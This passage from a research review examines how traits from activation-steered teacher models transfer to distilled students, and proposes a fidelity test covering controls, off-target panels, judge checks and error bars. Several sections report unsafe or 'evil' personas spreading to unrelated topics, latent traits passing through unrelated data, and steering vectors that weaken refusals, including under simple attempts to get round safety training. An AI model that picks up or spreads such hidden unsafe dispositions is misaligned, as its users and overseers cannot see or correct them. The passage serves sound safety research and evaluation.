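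The choice of layers made more difference. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 for home repairs, and training only the last three gave 0.37. If both lines had a = −0.5 (an invented value), both models would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time when 50% of their medical answers were unsafe. When 84% were unsafe, the model with its first layers trained would give unsafe home-repair advice 55% of the time, and the one with its last layers trained 45%. With the models pooled, slopes were lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of subjects. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers were trained.

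Mukherjee and colleagues then steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards unsafe answers, one layer at a time. The vector came from a model they had fine-tuned on the medical data, so both methods drew on the same source. Steering worked best at middle layers and often had little effect near the beginning or end. The slopes under steering were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth, whereas under fine-tuning they fell almost steadily from the first layers to the last.

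So the unsafe persona spread differently under the two methods, at least with respect to depth. This evidence is weaker than the fine-tuning results because it comes from one model and one persona. Where steering produced few unsafe answers, there was also too little variation to estimate a slope well. The listed sampling temperature was also higher for the steered models (1.0 against 0.7), which could change both rates.

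None of this establishes whether steering spreads a persona to other subjects more or less than fine-tuning does when both produce it equally often on the original subject. A distillation experiment could test this by comparing a steered teacher and its student when both give unsafe answers to, for example, 60% of medical questions. Their rates of unsafe answers about cooking and home repairs would show whether the student had also copied how far the persona spreads. Training one student on all layers and another on only the last few would show whether the choice of layers changes the result.

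## Why some students match their teachers better than others

The table sets out five experiments in which a student learned from a steered teacher.

| Experiment | Steering | Training text | Loss and trainable weights | What was measured | Result | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Vector Distillation in LLM Weights* | One layer, response tokens | Teacher's answers to questions that bring out the trait | KL over the whole vocabulary; LoRA at ranks 8 to 32, or all weights | Trait score, coherence | Recovered fraction of 0.77 to 0.97, from unreliable figures | Ordinary tasks, off-target behaviour, control student |
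| Blank and colleagues | One layer, prompt tokens | Teacher's number lists | Sampled tokens only; rank-8 LoRA, or all weights | Shift towards the trait, activations, prediction of teacher's text | All vectors transferred, but only those with a clear trait changed behaviour | Ordinary tasks |
| König and colleagues | Eight layers, newest token at each step | Teacher's answers to harmless prompts | Sampled tokens only; rank-16 LoRA | Unsafe answers | Recovered fraction of up to 0.61 in Qwen2.5 and 0.32 in Llama-2 | Ordinary tasks, random vectors |
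| Lu and colleagues | One layer, from the last prompt token on | Student's solutions to mathematics problems | Clipped KL; rank-64 LoRA | Mathematics, coding | Students gained 2.2 to 4.7 points in mathematics | Safety, other off-target behaviour |
| Li, An and colleagues | One layer, all tokens | Student's answers to harmful requests | Reverse KL on 50 tokens | Safety, refusals, ordinary tasks | Recovered fraction of 0.06 to 0.70 for safety, almost 0 for refusing harmless requests | Control student |

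Any two rows differ in several ways at once. For example, the first and third rows both include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the experiments used different traits, prompts, losses, layers and token positions. To find out why one student matches its teacher better than another, we need experiments that change one thing at a time. Only some of those experiments used steered teachers.

### Who writes the training text

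Training is off-policy when the teacher writes the training text, and on-policy when the student writes it and the teacher scores it. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this choice separately from the loss. They trained Llama students with one billion weights to copy teachers with eight billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. For each task, they combined both sources of text with both directions of the KL divergence and two learning rates, and ran each combination three times.

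Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference to accuracy. The best setting averaged 72% over the three tasks with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the divergence mattered more. Students trained with KL(P‖Q), where P is the teacher, scored 71% to 73% in every setting, while those trained with KL(Q‖P) scored from 35% to 72%. Damage to other abilities depended mainly on the learning rate. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points when the rate was five times as high.

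Piskorz and colleagues explain the difference between the two losses by their slopes. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of each loss with respect to the student's logit for token v is:

KL(P‖Q): Q(v) − P(v)

KL(Q‖P): Q(v) × [log(Q(v)/P(v)) − KL(Q‖P)]

Suppose a pirate teacher opens with "Ahoy" 90% of the time and "Hello" 10% of the time, while the student opens with "Ahoy" only 1% of the time. The slope with respect to the "Ahoy" logit is −0.89 under the first loss and −0.07 under the second. A negative slope means that training raises the logit, so the first loss pushes the student towards "Ahoy" about 13 times as hard. The second loss is therefore weak on words the student almost never uses, which is where a persona student most needs to change.

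In another test, closer to persona distillation, Piskorz and colleagues told a Qwen2.5 teacher with three billion weights to speak only Spanish, then trained students half that size on science questions. Nearly all the students' answers were in Spanish, except that students trained on their own text with the KL(Q‖P) loss mostly kept answering in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that once an answer has started in English, the teacher still assigns a reasonable probability to continuing in English, so the student can keep the loss low without changing language.

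We therefore shouldn't assume that the result for accuracy also holds for personas. Two students can get the same questions right and write in completely different ways, and in the Spanish test, whether KL(Q‖P) passed on the teacher's manner depended on the source of the text. Li, An and colleagues also paired student-written text with KL(Q‖P), and their Llama students copied little of the teacher's extra safety. But their Qwen students copied much more, so the pairing doesn't always prevent transfer.

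A steered teacher might also do better than the Spanish-speaking one, which had only a prompt. The steering vector acts at every new token, so it may keep pushing the output towards the persona even after a neutral opening. An experimenter could test this before any training by giving the steered teacher the first half of an ordinary answer and checking whether the persona appears in the second half.

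The effect of the learning rate is more likely to carry over to persona students, because it involves abilities the training didn't target. The amount of damage to those abilities may differ, since a persona student starts as a copy of its teacher without the steering vector and may need smaller changes.

Student-written text had a clear advantage when students trained on a puzzle with three numbers had to solve one with four. Students trained on their own text were 10% to 15% more accurate under both losses. Student-written text may also help with answers longer than those in the main experiments, which averaged 94 to 135 tokens. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, student-written text with KL(Q‖P) gave the best result, but each setting had only one run. For a persona, teacher-written text with KL(P‖Q) looks like the safer starting point, and student-written text with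 the same loss is worth trying if the persona fades on unfamiliar prompts.

With student-written text, a low training loss can be misleading. Early in training with KL(P‖Q), some students wrote almost random text. The teacher could not predict how it would continue either, so the two models' predictions were similarly uncertain and the divergence was small.

### Rank and optimiser

Nief and colleagues varied LoRA rank with everything else fixed, using prompted teachers and number lists. The best rank depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often (in per cent) students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf when trained and tested with the same system prompt.

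| Name in the system prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 |
| ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 |
| Claude | 46.0 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 56.5 |

A rank of 2 looks useless with the first prompt and fairly good with the other two. Feng found that the learning rate also changes which ranks work. So if rank 32 beats rank 8 for one persona, the result may depend on the prompt or learning rate, and doesn't necessarily show how complicated the persona is.

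Comparing ranks across experiments is even less informative. LoRA multiplies its correction by a scaling constant divided by the rank. Blank and colleagues used a ratio of 4, while König and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used 2. König and colleagues also used a learning rate 40 times that of Lu and colleagues.

The optimiser probably doesn't explain the differences in the first table. Blank and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent only for prompted teachers, and Nief and colleagues got preferences to transfer with either optimiser. In the steered experiments, Blank and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used a version of Adam, so the choice of optimiser can't explain why their results differ.

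### Full fine-tuning

Training all the weights gave the highest trait score in Makwana's experiment, but passed on no preference from the prompted teachers of Blank and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the students had very different things to learn. Makwana's training answers were full of the trait, and the loss used the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. The students of Blank and colleagues were trained only on numbers, without probabilities, and had to learn a faint pattern in them.

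LoRA may make a faint pattern easier to learn because it limits how the weights can change. A student whose weights can all change freely has more ways to fit the numbers without acquiring the preference. For example, Nief and colleagues suggest that it could memorise how often each digit occurs. More data should make those alternatives less likely, which is consistent with Feng's results.

There is no obvious reason for full fine-tuning to fail when the trait is plain in the text. Piskorz and colleagues trained all the weights in their main experiments, and presumably also in the Spanish test, where most students copied the teacher's language almost completely.

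Neither group's results show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning is better for copying a steered persona. Makwana's fully trained student led the rank-32 LoRA student by only 2.1 points, and the figures are unreliable. Blank and colleagues also compared the methods with steered teachers, and full fine-tuning passed on traits less often. But they trained the LoRA students for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the fully trained students for only three epochs at 0.00001. The lower rate may be reasonable, since full fine-tuning usually needs one, but the shorter training alone could explain why those students picked up traits less often.

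The training method could still affect how a student produces a trait. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on harmful data in Qwen2.5-32B. The model already had an internal direction for a misaligned persona, and whether training used it depended on the method. The study had no steered teacher, so it doesn't show which method would copy one more faithfully.

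### Steering strength and layer

König and colleagues varied only the steering strength, alpha. Llama-2 students hardly changed until steering was strong. König and colleagues argue that a weak signal in the training data can't explain this threshold, because Qwen2.5 students changed at the same values of alpha.

That argument wrongly assumes that the same alpha steers both models equally. The vectors were not scaled to a common length, and alpha = −0.10 raised the unsafe rate to 14% in the Llama-2 teacher and 23% in the Qwen2.5 teacher. It is fairer to compare students whose teachers have the same unsafe rate, and the students still differ. When the Llama-2 teacher's unsafe rate was 45%, its student's was 5%. By interpolation, a Qwen2.5 student with a teacher at 45% would have a rate of about 20%. However, teachers with the same unsafe rate may not carry equally strong signals in their harmless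 answers, so a weak signal remains a possible explanation.

A stronger steering vector can partly make up for having less training data. In the approximation that Chen, Ding and colleagues use for short vectors, the random error in what the student learns shrinks with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the vector's length. Doubling the vector's length should therefore halve the relative error, which would otherwise take four times as much data. If the same holds for the much longer vectors used in persona steering, a student needs far more training text to copy a weakly steered teacher than a strongly steered one.

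Lu and colleagues trained students of the DeepSeek model with teachers steered at strengths of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.75 at layer 18, and with teachers steered at layers 4, 13 and 23 at a strength of 0.3. The student of the chosen teacher (layer 18, strength 0.3) scored 71.9% in mathematics, and the other five scored 68.7% to 69.9%. All six beat the original model's 67.6%, but these are the best scores from several checkpoints, so the smallest gains could be luck. Across a 15-fold range of strengths, the student's score changed by about three points at most. These scores are weak evidence about fidelity, because the students were meant to get better at mathematics, not to write like their teachers.

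### How well the vector produces the trait

In the experiments of Blank and colleagues, the vectors for happiness and Gen-Z slang and the random vectors all had the same strength (a length of 40) and acted at layer 16, and the students trained in the same way on the same number of lists. Only the happiness students acquired a trait, so the difference must come from the direction of the vector. Comparisons with the other traits are less controlled because the researchers chose the strength separately for each one, up to 150 for Shakespearean language.

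The slang teacher, like its student, rarely used slang. A weak steering vector gives the student less of the trait to copy, but doesn't necessarily make it copy a smaller share.

The vector doesn't seem to need great precision. Lu and colleagues computed one vector from 512 problems and another from 16 of them, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.82. The student scored 71.9% with the 512-problem vector and 70.8% with the 16-problem one. A vector from 128 problems did slightly better than both, at 72.1%. This is mildly reassuring for persona vectors, which usually come from about 20 questions, although a character trait may be harder to capture than a tendency to finish a solution sooner.

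### Causes that no experiment has isolated

No experiment with a steered teacher has compared training prompts that bring out the trait with prompts that don't. Results with a prompted teacher suggest that more data can partly make up for prompts that don't bring it out. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a system prompt made the teacher evil, and students trained only on unrelated text. As the amount of text grew, the share of their answers rated unsafe rose from 2.0% to 33.7% according to a judge model, and from 3.3% to 38.0% according to human judges. The students' probability of opening a reply to a harmful request with a refusal hardly changed, so they picked up one part of the teacher's behaviour much more readily than another.

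The choice of steered tokens may also affect how well a student matches its teacher, though its effect is unknown. It could matter because the student's new weights act on every token, even if the teacher's vector acted on only some. The five experiments in the first table used four different arrangements. Morgulis and Hewitt steered all tokens, as Li, An and colleagues did, but at many more layers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Morgulis and Hewitt's method as adding the same vector at every layer except the first two and the last two. To test whether the choice of tokens matters, an experimenter could steer three teachers with the same vector, one on the prompt, one on the response and one on both. The strengths would have to differ to give all three teachers the same trait score, since models tolerate much stronger steering on the response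 alone.

It is also unknown how much of any gap arises because ordinary weight changes can't add a constant vector. Training the same student with and without an added bias would show this, as long as the learning rate is tuned separately for each.

Some students may match their teachers better because of chance differences in the generated training text. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number lists affected transfer much more than the training seed did. Blank and colleagues trained three students for each steering vector, but all three learned from the same set of lists, so their agreement doesn't show how much a new set would have changed the result.

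## Which models, prompts and scores a fidelity test needs

Every experiment with a steered teacher so far has lacked something a fidelity test needs, such as a control student, ordinary tasks or a measure of off-target behaviour. A team with one open model and one persona vector could include all of these in one test. The test needs only three trained students, so most of the work is choosing prompts and scoring answers.

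### The models to compare

| Model | How to make it | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No steering or training | Faults the model already had |
| Steered teacher | Original plus persona vector, at five or more strengths | That the student differs only because its persona is weaker |
| Student | Trained on the teacher's answers at one of those strengths | (the model under test) |
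| Control student | Trained in the same way on the original's answers | That distillation alone caused a change |
| Random-vector teacher and its student | Same layer, tokens and vector length, but an unrelated direction | That any disturbance of that size would have done the same |
| Prompted model | Original with a system prompt asking for the trait | That a side effect is peculiar to steering, when it comes with the trait |

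Blank and colleagues found that students also learn random vectors, so a student could lose ability because it imitated a steered model, whatever the vector. If the persona student and a student trained to copy a randomly steered model both lose five points in mathematics, the persona is probably not the cause.

A control vector of random numbers may point in a direction that real activations rarely take. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a better control. They shuffle the labels that mark which answers have the trait, then compute a vector in the usual way. The two shuffled groups have similar averages, so this vector will usually be short, and the team should rescale it to the length of the persona vector.

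It isn't clear how much harm to expect from a random vector. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that random directions changed a judge's scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, while *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that they noticeably increased harmful compliance. Ong and colleagues' check was small and used one random seed, so it doesn't rule out an effect on refusals.

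Comparing the steered model with a prompted one shows whether steering was worth copying. Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a concept, including prompts, LoRA and many kinds of steering. On average, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another model also caused more side effects. A student could therefore faithfully copy a steered teacher that does worse than a well-prompted model.

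Prompts can also produce the behaviour in contexts where it wasn't requested. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models quirks tied to a context, such as recommending Italian dishes whenever food comes up. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in up to 12.5% of the prompted models' answers, but in at most 1.0% of the trained models' and 3.2% of the distilled students'. Part of that difference arises because the researchers kept only students with low rates in an earlier check.

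The team should choose the training strength before seeing any student's results, and report how it chose. In *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a standard filter rejects any steering setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 in KL divergence. Without the filter, side effects often more than doubled. A teacher that passed such a filter has less damage for its student to copy, so its student can look better than the student of a teacher that did not pass one.

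### Prompts that test the persona

The 20 held-out questions from the persona-vector recipe are a reasonable start, but the same model wrote them in the same request as the 20 used to compute the vector. A second set from another source would show whether the student also expresses the trait on other styles of question. All models should answer both sets under several system prompts, since a persona can depend on the system prompt used in training.

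The next prompts cover unfamiliar topics, such as a recipe, a tax question or a bug in some code. The student should match the teacher's trait score on these prompts, whether that score is high or low. If a cheerful teacher stays cheerful while fixing code but its student turns neutral, the student has failed to copy that behavior, even if users prefer the neutral replies.

Changing the language is an easy way to make prompts less familiar. Yang and colleagues calibrated each method on English instructions, then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The table gives their Gemma-2-2B results for steering with a difference of average activations, which is close to the persona recipe, and for LoRA trained on examples of the concept. Scores run from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the original model's score in the same language.

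| Method | Prompts | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Steering | Other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | English | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoRA | Other languages | 1.12 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The steered model expressed the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but it lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency. Steering and LoRA reduced relevance by about the same amount in English and differed only in the other languages, so a test in one language can miss a difference between a steered model and a trained one. Because LoRA expressed the concept far more strongly, these rows don't show which method is better at equal strength.

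To test long conversations, the team can write 20 user messages in advance, send them to every model, and score the trait at several points. Each model continues from its own earlier replies, as it would in use, so a small early difference can grow. A second version replaces those replies with the same neutral text for every model and scores only the next answer. If the student keeps its persona in the first version but loses it in the second, it was probably relying on its earlier replies to stay in character.

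In the last set of prompts, a user or developer tries to end the persona. A user might ask a cheerful assistant to stop joking, then explain that a relative has died, or a developer might put the opposite trait in the system prompt. The teacher's steering vector still acts at every token, but the student has only its weights. The student's training data may have contained no such requests, so it could drop the persona at once or keep it more persistently than the teacher does. The team should record whether the trait disappears from the next answer and whether it returns a few turns later.

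### Scores beyond the average

The recovered fraction compares only averages, so the spread of scores needs a separate measure. Suppose the teacher's four answers score 0, 100, 100 and 100, and the student's score 70, 75, 75 and 80. Both average 75. We can compare the spread by sorting each list and averaging the gaps between scores in the same position. The gaps here are 70, 25, 25 and 20, which average 35 points.

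A teacher and student can have the same mean and spread of scores but still disagree on individual questions. For example, the teacher might average 90, 60 and 30 on three questions while the student averages 30, 60 and 90. A test can measure this disagreement by averaging the scores of several answers to each question, taking the absolute difference between teacher and student on each one, and averaging those differences (40 points in this example). A correlation across questions would also reveal the reversal, but it becomes useless when the teacher scores above 90 on nearly every question.

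Answers are sampled at random, so even a perfect student's answers would differ somewhat from the teacher's. The teacher should therefore answer every question in two separate batches, once in each. The difference between the batches is roughly how much a perfect student would differ from the teacher.

### Equivalent steering strength

A student usually shows its trait somewhat more weakly than its teacher, and weaker steering also does less damage. A direct comparison therefore doesn't show whether the student's persona is different or only weaker. The teacher's dose-response curve can separate these two cases, as with the Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 students. The curve gives the equivalent steering strength, α*, at which the teacher's trait score equals the student's.

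Here is an invented example in which the student learned from the teacher at a strength of 2.

| Model | Trait | Coherence | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 98 | 78 |
| Teacher, α = 1 | 30 | 96 | 76 |
| Teacher, α = 1.5 | 60 | 93 | 73 |
| Teacher, α = 2 | 85 | 88 | 68 |
| Control student | 5 | 98 | 78 |
| Student | 70 | 92 | 74 |

The student's 70 lies two fifths of the way from 60 to 85, so α* is 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.7. By the same interpolation, the teacher at 1.7 would score 91 for coherence and 71 for mathematics. The student scores six points higher than its teacher in mathematics. The teacher at 1.7 also gains three of those points, so they come from the weaker persona. The other three are a real difference between the student and steering. Coherence differs by only one point at equal trait strength, but by four in the direct comparison.

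The control student matches the original model here, so the student's scores need no correction. If distillation alone had raised the trait score by four points, the team would subtract four from the student's score before looking for α*. The team should also run the teacher at α = 1.7 instead of interpolating linearly between two measurements, because dose-response curves aren't linear.

The equivalent strength, α*, may not be unique. Bas and Novak found that trait scores usually rise with steering strength and then fall, while coherence only falls. A teacher might therefore score 70 at strength 1.7 and again at strength 4, where its answers are becoming incoherent. If the student is coherent, the lower strength is the sensible match. If the student scores higher than the teacher does at any strength, α* doesn't exist, and the report should give the scores instead.

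Another way to equalise the trait is to adjust training. Szablewski and colleagues tuned learning rates and amounts of data until nearly all the models in a family showed their quirk at rates within six percentage points of a reference model's. This suits a study of how training methods differ, but it is less suitable for a fidelity test because it changes the student being tested. A matched score also guarantees little, since their models with similar rates still differed greatly in how easily tools that inspect activations could identify the quirk.

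### KL divergence depends on who wrote the text

A student that closely matches the teacher on text the teacher wrote can still diverge widely from it on text the student wrote, because the student may have learned little about how to continue after a sentence the teacher wouldn't have written.

Suppose each model chooses only whether its next sentence is in pirate speech or plain English. The teacher chooses pirate speech 99% of the time, whatever came before. The student continues in the style of its last sentence 95% of the time. Write P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's. After a pirate sentence, the divergence is

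KL(P‖Q) = 0.99 log (0.99/0.95) + 0.01 log (0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.02

After a plain sentence, the student returns to pirate speech only 5% of the time:

KL(P‖Q) = 0.99 log (0.99/0.05) + 0.01 log (0.01/0.95) ≈ 2.91

In the teacher's text, 99% of sentences are in pirate speech, so the average divergence is about 0.05. The student leaves pirate speech and returns to it at the same rate, so in a long conversation it writes half its sentences in plain English, and the average divergence on its own text is about 1.47. A team that measured divergence only on the teacher's text would wrongly report a nearly perfect copy.

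A divergence means little without something to compare it with. One natural scale is the divergence between the teacher and the original model, with probabilities O, on the same text:

share of the gap closed = 1 − KL(P‖Q) / KL(P‖O)

If the original model uses pirate speech 1% of the time, KL(P‖O) is 4.50, and the student has closed 99% of the gap on the teacher's text and 67% on its own text. Blank and colleagues' cross-entropy comparison gives the same kind of information for teacher text, because the student's cross-entropy exceeds the teacher's by KL(P‖Q) on average. A persona test should make this comparison on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

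A student trained on another persona is a useful extra comparison. If it closes nearly as much of the gap on the pirate teacher's text as the pirate student does, the gain must come from something the two personas share, such as longer answers.

Neither divergence can replace free generation. The divergence on student text can be low because the student writes unpredictable noise, as happened early in some of Piskorz and colleagues' training runs. The three results are most useful together. In the pirate example, a low divergence on teacher text and a high one on student text show that the student fails to return to the persona. More training on the teacher's answers would help little with that, but training on the student's own text might help.

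### Ability compared with the original and with the teacher

The student's capability score needs to be compared with both the original model's and the teacher's. In the invented example above, the student scores 74 in mathematics, the original 78 and the teacher 68. The student keeps 95% of the original model's score, which matters to anyone who wants to use it. Steering lowered the teacher's score by ten points, and the student's is only four points below the original. Its recovered fraction is therefore 0.4 for the damage, compared with 0.81 for the trait.

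Equal totals don't prove fidelity either, because the student may get different questions wrong. The team should identify the questions that steering made the teacher get wrong, then compare how many of them the student and the control student also get wrong.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. In *SteeringSafety*, scores on reasoning tests shifted by less than two percentage points on average whichever behaviour the steering targeted, so a student could match its teacher on those tests without copying much. Tests that require written answers are more likely to reveal damage. Yang and colleagues include mathematics problems, checks on whether the model obeys exact formatting instructions, and a judge's rating of whether an answer addresses the question. A persona can make answers much less relevant, which is easy to overlook because a fluent, coherent answer can still ignore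 the user.

### A fixed panel for off-target behaviour

Steering has too many side effects for a few spot checks to be enough, so a fidelity test needs a broad panel of behaviours. Ong and colleagues steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and measured the effect on 67. They found a reliable effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours they tested, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. Most were modest, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The panel should be fixed before training to avoid reporting only the behaviours that happened to match.

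| Area | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Other traits | Trait scores for a dozen unrelated traits, such as sycophancy, politeness and apathy |
| Honesty | Common misconceptions repeated as fact; false premises accepted; missing information admitted |
| Refusals | Harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with actual accuracy |
| Style | Length, formatting, vocabulary and unprompted advice |

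A fidelity test should measure calibration because ordinary accuracy tests miss it. Answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. A persona could raise the stated confidence to 99% without changing any of the answers.

A fidelity test needs both harmful and harmless requests to compare refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six models steered towards traits with no obvious connection to safety, such as openness. Some vectors made the models more willing to answer harmful requests and others less willing, and the effect was larger when the requests came with simple attempts to get round safety training. They also tested two of the vectors on harmless requests. The one that weakened safety reduced wrongful refusals, and the one that strengthened it increased them. A student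 that refuses more harmful requests than its teacher may therefore be safer, or it may just refuse more of everything.

The evidence conflicts on whether these effects can be calculated from the vectors, which would save the work of measuring them. In five of the six models in the audit, the angle between a vector and the model's refusal direction closely predicted the vector's effect on safety. Ong and colleagues found no such relation with judged refusals in a Gemma model with four billion weights. The exception in the audit was its smallest model, with three billion weights, so size could explain the conflict, although the two groups also used different prompts and measures.

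*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that the part of a steering vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended behaviour. If so, a student model could learn one part better than the other, and its trait score would not be enough to tell which.

The prompts also need to cover situations where the behaviour can appear. Ong and colleagues used 16 prompts from each of six settings, including coding, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests, and sampled four answers to each prompt at each of five strengths. For one persona, that comes to 96 × 5 × 4, or 1,920 answers from the teacher, plus 384 from each student. The whole study used about 128,000 answers per model, but testing a single persona takes only a small part of that.

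### Comparing two profiles of change

For each behaviour on the panel, the teacher's change is its score minus the original's, and the student's change is its score minus the control student's. The temptation is to boil each list of changes down to one number. Siu and colleagues do this with a measure they call entanglement, the square root of the average squared change. It works well for ranking steering methods by how much they disturb, but it can't show whether two models changed in the same way. In this invented example, both models have an entanglement of 9.0:

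| Behaviour | Teacher's change | Student's change |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +12 | +12 |
| Refuses harmful requests | −10 | 0 |
| Admits uncertainty | 0 | −10 |

The student has kept the refusals that the teacher lost, and lost a habit that the teacher kept. Taking the difference on each row before squaring exposes this:

profile gap = √ [average of (student's change − teacher's change)²]

A perfect copy would have a gap of 0, but here the gap is 8.2, nearly as large as the changes themselves. In practice, too, two models can change by similar amounts in opposite directions. In *SteeringSafety*, steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 28 points to the left and another's 25 points to the right.

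Correlating the two profiles has a different flaw, which is that two unrelated personas would have similar profiles if both made a model wordier. In Ong and colleagues' data, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects, and it runs from terse models to ones that explain more, give more examples and take more initiative. The team can check for this by correlating the student's profile with that of a teacher steered towards another trait. If that correlation is nearly as high as the one with the student's own teacher, the student may have copied little beyond the wordiness. The team should publish the full list of changes in any case, because the average gap can be small even when the gap in refusals is large.

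No panel covers everything, but a language model can read transcripts and look for differences the panel misses. Szablewski and colleagues gave a language model samples of output from another model with a quirk and asked it to guess what was unusual. A separate judge that had been told the quirk then rated the guess. A fidelity test could give such an investigator unlabelled teacher and student answers to the same ordinary prompts, ask how the two sets differ, and check its guesses against fresh answers. Finding no difference would be weak evidence of a match, because Szablewski and colleagues' investigator rarely identified quirks known to be present when it saw only ordinary output.

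### Choosing and checking the judge

Most of these scores come from a language model acting as judge. In the usual persona recipe, the same judge, with the same rubric, often also filters the answers used to compute the vector. If it scores rude answers as evil, the vector will contain rudeness, and the teacher and student will then get high evil scores for being rude. Using a judge from another company, with a separately written rubric, makes this less likely.

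The judge should not know which model wrote an answer. The team can remove the labels, mix answers from all the models in random order and include some answers twice to check the judge's consistency. Blinding is never complete, since strong steering can leave recognisable oddities in the text. Scoring the original model's answers gives a rough false-alarm rate. In Szablewski and colleagues' work, the judge found quirks in 0.02% of answers to unrelated prompts from models that had none. They attributed these cases to judge errors and a few badly chosen prompts.

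Two judge models can agree closely and still score inaccurately. Ong and colleagues had a judge from a second model family rescore some of their answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. They then compared the first judge with human ratings on 15 important behaviours, requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.70. Only four behaviours passed: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30.

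That human check was limited. One of the researchers rated 20 answers per behaviour without seeing the judge's scores, starting from drafts written by a language model. The small sample makes the correlation imprecise, and the drafts may have biased the ratings towards what a model would say. Still, two judges that agree almost perfectly with each other can both disagree with a person, so a fidelity test should not rely on a second judge alone.

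Bas and Novak warn that a judge may score exaggerated answers higher than subtle, realistic ones, which is the most worrying error when scoring a persona. A heavily steered teacher is more likely to exaggerate than its student, so this bias would make the student seem to have lost part of the trait when it had lost only the exaggeration. Scores from 0 to 100 can't distinguish these two losses, but people can if they compare a teacher answer and a student answer side by side and say which shows more of the trait and which sounds more natural.

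At least two people who didn't train the models should do these ratings, using answers from every model and from the whole range of judge scores. Answers from the middle of the range are especially useful, because almost any judge can tell the extremes apart. The team should also compare the judge with the raters separately for the teacher and the student, because judge errors that differ between the two would distort the recovered fraction.

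## Telling a real gap from noise

A gap between a student's score and its teacher's may be due to chance, since both models sample their answers at random. Suppose a steered teacher has a mean trait score of 94 and its student 89. Each model answered the same 20 questions ten times, and each model's 200 scores have a standard deviation of 13. To judge whether the five-point gap is real, researchers need its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if they repeated the test.

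### Repeated answers to the same question

If all the answers were independent, the standard error of each mean would be 13/√200, or 0.92. The standard error of the gap would be √(0.92² + 0.92²), or 1.3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it would run from about 2.5 to 7.5, and the gap would look real.

But ten answers to one question tend to be alike, because some questions bring out the trait nearly every time and others rarely do. If two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of

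√(1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = √5.5 ≈ 2.35

It becomes 3.05, and the interval runs from about −1 to 11. The student might match its teacher exactly or fall ten points short.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard error formulas for clustered data, such as several answers to the same question, that estimate the correlation from the scores themselves. When every question has the same number of answers, it is enough to average the scores for each question and treat those averages as the data. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent.

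Rewording a question creates clusters too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether fine-tuning had made models less safe, asking most questions in six wordings. The correlation among answers to these wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

### Pairing by question

The interval from −1 to 11 was calculated as if the two models had answered separate samples of questions, although both answered the same 20. A question that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the gap. Pairing removes this shared variation by subtracting the student's average from the teacher's on each question. The standard error is the standard deviation of those 20 differences, divided by √20.

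Suppose the two models' underlying averages have a correlation of 0.8 across questions. Pairing then cuts the standard error from 3.05 to 1.6, and the interval runs from 1.9 to 8.1, so the gap is real. With 20 questions, the multiplier should be 2.09 instead of 1.96, which widens the interval slightly. If the averages were uncorrelated, pairing would not reduce the standard error.

The same 200 answers per model would be more informative if they covered more questions. With two answers to each of 100 questions, the standard error in this example would be 1.1. Miller shows that extra answers per question stop helping once random variation between answers is small compared with the differences between questions. A more consistent judge may not help much either, since the automatic scorer caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's drift experiments.

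### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

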